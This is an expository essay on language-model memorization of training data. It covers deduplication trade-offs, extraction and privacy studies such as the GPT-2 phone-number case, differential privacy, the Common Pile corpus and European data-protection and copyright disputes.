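Deduplication cannot protect a text that has no copies. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, studied such passages in two open models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They gave each model 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn the next 64 tokens it generated into the passage's actual text. To exclude simple patterns, they used only passages that zlib could shrink by less than 20%.

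They confirmed that repeated passages make up most of what models memorize. The models had not memorized the vast majority of passages that appeared only once in the training data, but further training did not gradually erase the ones they had. Sometimes a model would fail to reproduce a passage at one point in training and then produce it almost word for word later, without having seen it again in between.

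Duan and colleagues call these memories latent. They could bring the memories out early by making 200 copies of the model, adding slight random noise to each copy's parameters, and keeping the best result. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four temperatures did not work reliably. An ordinary user could not use the noise method, because it requires access to the parameters and the true text to identify the best result.

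This is consistent with the 2022 study, which found that under free sampling, models very rarely regenerate text that appears only once in the training data, but did not show that they never memorize it. Deduplication is therefore only a partial defence. An address that appears on one page is less likely to leak than one that appears on ten, but it still can.

Some of the passages counted as appearing only once may also have had near-copies in the data. Duan and colleagues counted a passage as repeated only if another text shared a run of at least 30 tokens with it, so they would have missed near-copies with changes scattered throughout. Their printed examples include an automatic reply from an Ubuntu chat channel and a blog disclaimer, both of which are kinds of text that circulate in many slightly different versions. The study is good evidence that models can memorize text after one exposure,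 but weaker evidence about how often this happens with unique text.

### What deduplication costs

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel wrote that deduplication comes at "little-to-no cost in model performance". They relied on Lee and colleagues, who had reported "no observed disadvantages" and found that training on deduplicated data did not raise perplexity. But perplexity is only one measure of performance, and Raffel and his coauthors mentioned closed-book question answering, which can depend on memorized facts, as a possible exception.

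Later in 2022, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal, Raffel and others, reported that models answered a question more accurately when more training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. Some repetition is therefore useful, and removing every restatement of a fact would probably make a model less knowledgeable. This does not mean that deduplication harms knowledge, because two documents that state the same fact in different words can both survive it.

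Anyone building a dataset must also decide how much duplicated text to remove. In 2023, the evidence favoured removing a lot. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), less aggressive settings caught fewer duplicates and produced worse models. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Raffel and his colleagues began with the same assumption that removing more was better. They used MinHash, which estimates the overlap between documents from short numerical fingerprints, to find clusters of similar pages across 96 snapshots of the web. They then kept one page from each cluster.

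Deduplicating across all snapshots gave results only slightly better than no deduplication and far behind RefinedWeb. When the team deduplicated each snapshot separately, which kept copies that appeared in different snapshots, they matched RefinedWeb. They traced the problem to the pages that global deduplication kept. In a 2013 snapshot, the last one processed, those pages made worse training data than the pages removed. Presumably, pages worth keeping online appear in many snapshots, while spam and broken text are more often unique.

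*DataComp-LM* (2024) similarly reports that many duplicates left in another web dataset did not seem to hurt performance. Its developers conjecture that only large numbers of duplicates do harm, or that aggressive deduplication removes good documents. The result may not hold as models grow. When Kazdan and colleagues trained models of up to 344 million parameters on limited pools of documents, the repetition barely affected the smallest models but did increasing harm to larger ones.

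*FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor that Raffel also co-authored, deduplicated globally within each language. This generally improved the models, but the size of the improvement varied widely and had no clear link to how much text a language had. *FineWeb2* also recorded how many copies of each remaining document there had been, so that some documents could later be repeated on purpose. *K2-V2* (2025) likewise removed near-duplicates before choosing what to repeat. It cites a lower risk of memorization as one benefit of deduplication, although repeating documents gives up part of that benefit.

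These results narrow the 2022 claim without overturning it. C4 comes from a single snapshot, so it could not contain copies from different snapshots, and even FineWeb's global deduplication was slightly better than none. But the FineWeb team chose its method by benchmark scores, not by leakage, and the method that scores best may not be the one that leaks least. A page that stays unchanged through ten snapshots can appear ten times in the version that scored best, and Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models generate text with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as text that appears once.

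## From the findings to rules for data: the Common Pile and privacy law

GPT-2 was trained on public web pages, and in their extraction study Carlini and colleagues argue that whether extracting such text violates privacy depends on how privacy is defined. On a narrow view, a model violates privacy only by revealing confidential text, such as private e-mails. They also apply a broader view, contextual integrity, under which a privacy violation occurs when information leaves the setting in which people shared it. The person whose details the study shows in masked form had posted an address, an e-mail address and a phone number as contact information for a software project. A chatbot that gave the number to a stranger asking about something else would take it out of that setting, even though it was never secret.

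Four of Raffel's co-authors on the paper developed the argument in a blog post, *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021). They call this person Peter W and report that his details were on six professional pages. Search engines also collect such pages, they note, but display them only as search results, whereas GPT-2 can put a real name into any kind of text. In one sample, it invented a chat about transgender rights between two real users. Their usernames appeared only twice on the web, both times in private logs that someone had leaked as part of a harassment campaign.

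The objection still has some merit in Peter W's case, because his number is easier to find with a web search than with a language model. It is much weaker for leaked logs, and for text that has since disappeared from the web, some of which GPT-2 also reproduced. Deleting a page does not change a model that has already trained on it. Wallace and colleagues thought it was unclear whether "right to be forgotten" laws let people remove their data from a training set, and whether a developer would then have to retrain the model from scratch.

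### Filtering, deduplication and audits

The most direct safeguard is to filter personal data out before training. Wallace and colleagues doubt that software can do this well at the scale of the web, since it would have to delete Peter W's details but keep the biography of a US president. Deduplication avoids this problem because it does not need to recognize personal data. The GPT-2 paper recommended it as a measure that helps but cannot prevent all attacks, and the 2022 retraining result supports both claims.

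Developers can also audit a model by attacking it themselves before release. An audit can prove that a model leaks, but finding no leaks doesn't prove there are none, because the result can depend heavily on the exact prompt, as GPT-2's recitation of π showed. An auditor who tries too few prompts may miss much of what a model has memorized.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these safeguards that comes with a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

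Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, someone examining the finished model can barely tell whether the record was in the data. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far any one record can move the parameters and adding random noise at each training step. This slows training, and it usually lowers accuracy because the model also misses rare but useful patterns.

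The guarantee covers one record, but on the web one person's data may be spread over several. If each page is a record and a phone number appears on k pages, the limit on the phone number's influence rises from e^ε to e^(kε), leaving δ aside. With ε = 1, a phone number on one page can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7. The limit is about 400 for Peter W's six pages and about 22,000 for ten pages. The actual influence may be far smaller, but a limit of 22,000 guarantees very little.

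Wallace and colleagues conclude that the most effective approach would be to combine all the pages about a person into one record. They see no clear way to do this at scale, especially since one page can contain details of many people. Removing duplicates first makes the guarantee more useful, because it lowers k.

Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, with differential privacy from the start, at an ε of no more than 2. Google's tests detected no memorization, but the model performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. The privacy guarantee applies to each 1,024-token sequence, so it is weaker for anyone whose details appear in several sequences.

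### The Common Pile

Wallace and colleagues ended their post by suggesting that developers put more money into curating training data. Raffel's group has since curated data on a large scale, though mainly because of concerns about copyright and consent. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes an 8 TB corpus from 30 sources, including research papers, program code, court decisions and old books. The paper lists Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and Raffel as equal contributors.

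The corpus contains only public domain text and openly licensed text, which the rights holder lets anyone use, change and share for any purpose. It therefore excludes text under licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. The team also left out text written by language models, because it is unclear whether anyone can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

Checking licences took more work than setting the rule, because people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant. The team excluded sources when they weren't confident that the licence came from the copyright holder. For web pages, they used software to search 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those where every page had such a licence. They did not accept dataset-wide licences as evidence, because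 these do not cover the individual documents. FineWeb, which Raffel also co-authored, has a dataset-wide licence.

Before training any models, the team filtered the corpus down to 1.8 TB. Pattern-matching software replaced e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. The team also removed documents that shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences with another document, reasoning that duplicates make models worse and increase memorization. These steps apply only to the filtered training set, while the Common Pile itself is available in a fairly raw form.

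The team then trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, Comma v0.1-1T on 1 trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on 2 trillion. On average they performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. The Llama models were already old in 2025, and the newer Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3 on the same tests, compared with 54.7 for Comma v0.1-1T. The comparison with Llama is the fairer test of the licence rules, and it suggests that the rules did little to reduce performance at this scale.

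### What the cleaning leaves in

The pattern matching would have removed Peter W's e-mail address and phone number but left his name and street address. The team also skipped this step for seven sources. Four of them consist largely of old books, where there would be little to find, but another consists of US government publications. The paper also does not describe using pattern matching on program code, except for text taken from HTML files. This gap is significant because Peter W had posted his details for a software project.

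The 90% rule is also less thorough than the deduplication tested in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, which removed exact repeats of 50 tokens or more even when the surrounding documents differed. The Common Pile team, by contrast, compared whole documents. A 1,000-word page has 981 overlapping 20-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters 20 of them. Five scattered changes leave 881 sequences intact, or 89.8%, just under the threshold, so both versions stay. Short passages that recur on otherwise different pages also stay, as in OpenWebText, unless one of the team's filters for standard text removes them.

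Training then added more repetition. The team trained the 1-trillion-token model on many sources six times, and on some of these twice more in a final phase. The larger run doubled these counts, so it used some sources, such as news and open textbooks, 16 times. Kandpal and colleagues call this excessive, though their concern is that repeated data becomes less useful for training.

The larger model's training made 12 passes through the logs of Ubuntu's public chat channels, where people have discussed the Linux operating system since 2004. In the 2022 study, doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the regeneration rate. If that held from one pass to 12, the model would produce a given line from the logs about 50 times as often as after a single pass. But the rate for text that occurs once is very low. Of the random strings that GPT-2 reproduced from single pages, the least repeated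 had appeared about 120 times in training. Comma has more than four times as many parameters as GPT-2, so it may need fewer repeats.

The chat logs are in the public domain, so copyright does not prevent their use, but the waiver covers only the right to copy the words. Asking for help with a laptop in 2006 did not mean agreeing to let a language model repeat personal details from the conversation, and the person asking could not have agreed for anyone else mentioned in it. The team acknowledges a similar problem with authors, who may not have had AI training in mind when they chose an open licence.

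The paper tests the Comma models on knowledge, reasoning and programming, but not on memorization. Outsiders could test for memorization themselves, because the models and their training data are public. EleutherAI, one of the organizations behind the corpus, says in its post *The Common Pile v0.1* that research on memorization and privacy is impossible without access to training data.

### Consent and authorship

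Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, object that developers nearly always use people's writing without explicit consent or payment. They focus mainly on payment. For 64 models, they estimate the cost of paying people to write the training text from scratch, at 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour. Even at these deliberately low rates, the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

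Payment would require consent, so Kandpal and Raffel call for research on opt-in collection, in which people actively agree to the use of their text. Website owners now have to opt out by blocking scrapers, and there is evidence that AI companies routinely ignore such requests. Kandpal and Raffel also want verified records of who wrote each web page, since most pages have no machine-readable information about their authors.

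Both proposals could help protect privacy, although the paper doesn't argue for them on those grounds. Opt-in collection would let writers decide whether their text should move to a new setting, which is the concern of contextual integrity. Authorship records would let developers group pages by writer, which would ease part of the difficulty of applying differential privacy to web text. Neither proposal would protect people whom others write about, and a system that links every page to a verified person could itself threaten privacy.

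### Does a model contain personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, including the right to have it corrected or erased. Whether they can use these rights against a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about this.

In the discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, a German state authority, argues that a language model does not contain personal data. A model processes the name "Mia Müller" as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to anyone, and its parameters record only how such fragments relate to each other. The authority doubts that extraction attacks change this. Under EU case law, information is personal data only if someone can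 identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort, and such attacks might not meet either condition. On this view, people can demand the correction of a chatbot's output but not of the model, and a company may use a model even if its developer trained it unlawfully.

The argument about fragments would apply equally to a text file, whose individual letters don't refer to anyone either. What matters is whether someone can recover them in the right order. The argument about effort is better, but the GPT-2 study, which the authority cites, gives it little support. The authority says attackers need the original training data to confirm a match, but Carlini and colleagues first confirmed theirs with web searches. The authority also considers reproduction unlikely without a targeted attack, but Carlini and colleagues found a memorized passage among 1,000 ordinary samples that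 OpenAI had published from GPT-3. The 2022 study, which the authority does not cite, would have supported the argument better because it shows that models rarely regenerate text that occurs only once.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to ensure that national authorities apply the GDPR consistently, took a different view in December 2024. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it directly, and of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, is insignificant for every person in the training data. National authorities are to decide this case by case, and they may expect more testing of a public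 model than of one that only employees can use. The EDPB cites the GPT-2 study as part of the research on extraction.

The opinion lists evidence that authorities can consider, including the choice of sources, filtering, differential privacy and tests against known attacks. Some of the Common Pile's cleaning steps would count in a developer's favour. The list also includes methods that reduce overfitting, although weight decay and dropout had no clear effect in the experiments with planted secrets. Deduplication, for which there is much better evidence, is not on the list, but an authority could still consider it because the list is not exhaustive.

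In July 2025, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models, stating that they can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. This does not settle the legal question, because the Hamburg authority also accepts that a model's output can contain personal data.

In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief for the International Center for Law & Economics, Stout (2026) argues that privacy law should focus on what models output, because memorization is rare and mostly affects repeated text. The argument mainly concerns US law, where federal privacy statutes regulate how particular organizations handle and disclose data. The health privacy law, for example, applies to hospitals and insurers but generally not to the developer of a general-purpose model. Stout also points out that a model may correctly guess that someone is a lawyer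 in Chicago without having memorized anything about them.

The brief's use of the GPT-2 study is less convincing. Stout presents the study's loose lower bound of 0.1% as the actual rate. Carlini (2025) had already warned, in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, against treating the study's count of memorized texts as a measure of how much models memorize. The one-third success rate among hand-checked samples is not a general rate either, because the researchers had picked the samples most likely to be memorized. Stout also classes phone numbers as highly predictable text, but the digits usually are not predictable, even if the words around them are.

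The EDPB's question is about the risk to each person rather than the average, so even an accurate low rate would not answer it. Stout expects people with a large online presence to be most at risk, but GPT-2 reproduced Peter W's details even though they appeared on only six pages.

### Copyright

A similar dispute is under way in copyright law. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that song lyrics memorized by OpenAI's models count as copies, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music rights society. A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann had earlier argued that a model contains a copy of whatever it has memorized. Carlini is wary of using privacy research to decide such cases, because his studies look for personal details rather than creative works, test the worst case, and report minimum amounts of memorization. Lawyers on both sides have cited them anyway. One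 filing compared 109 copied images with 175 million generated ones, although the researchers had generated the 175 million by running 350,000 prompts 500 times each. Carlini thinks lawyers can conclude only that models sometimes output their training data. In a case about GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, a US court found one of these studies unpersuasive, partly because it did not concern the plaintiffs' own code.
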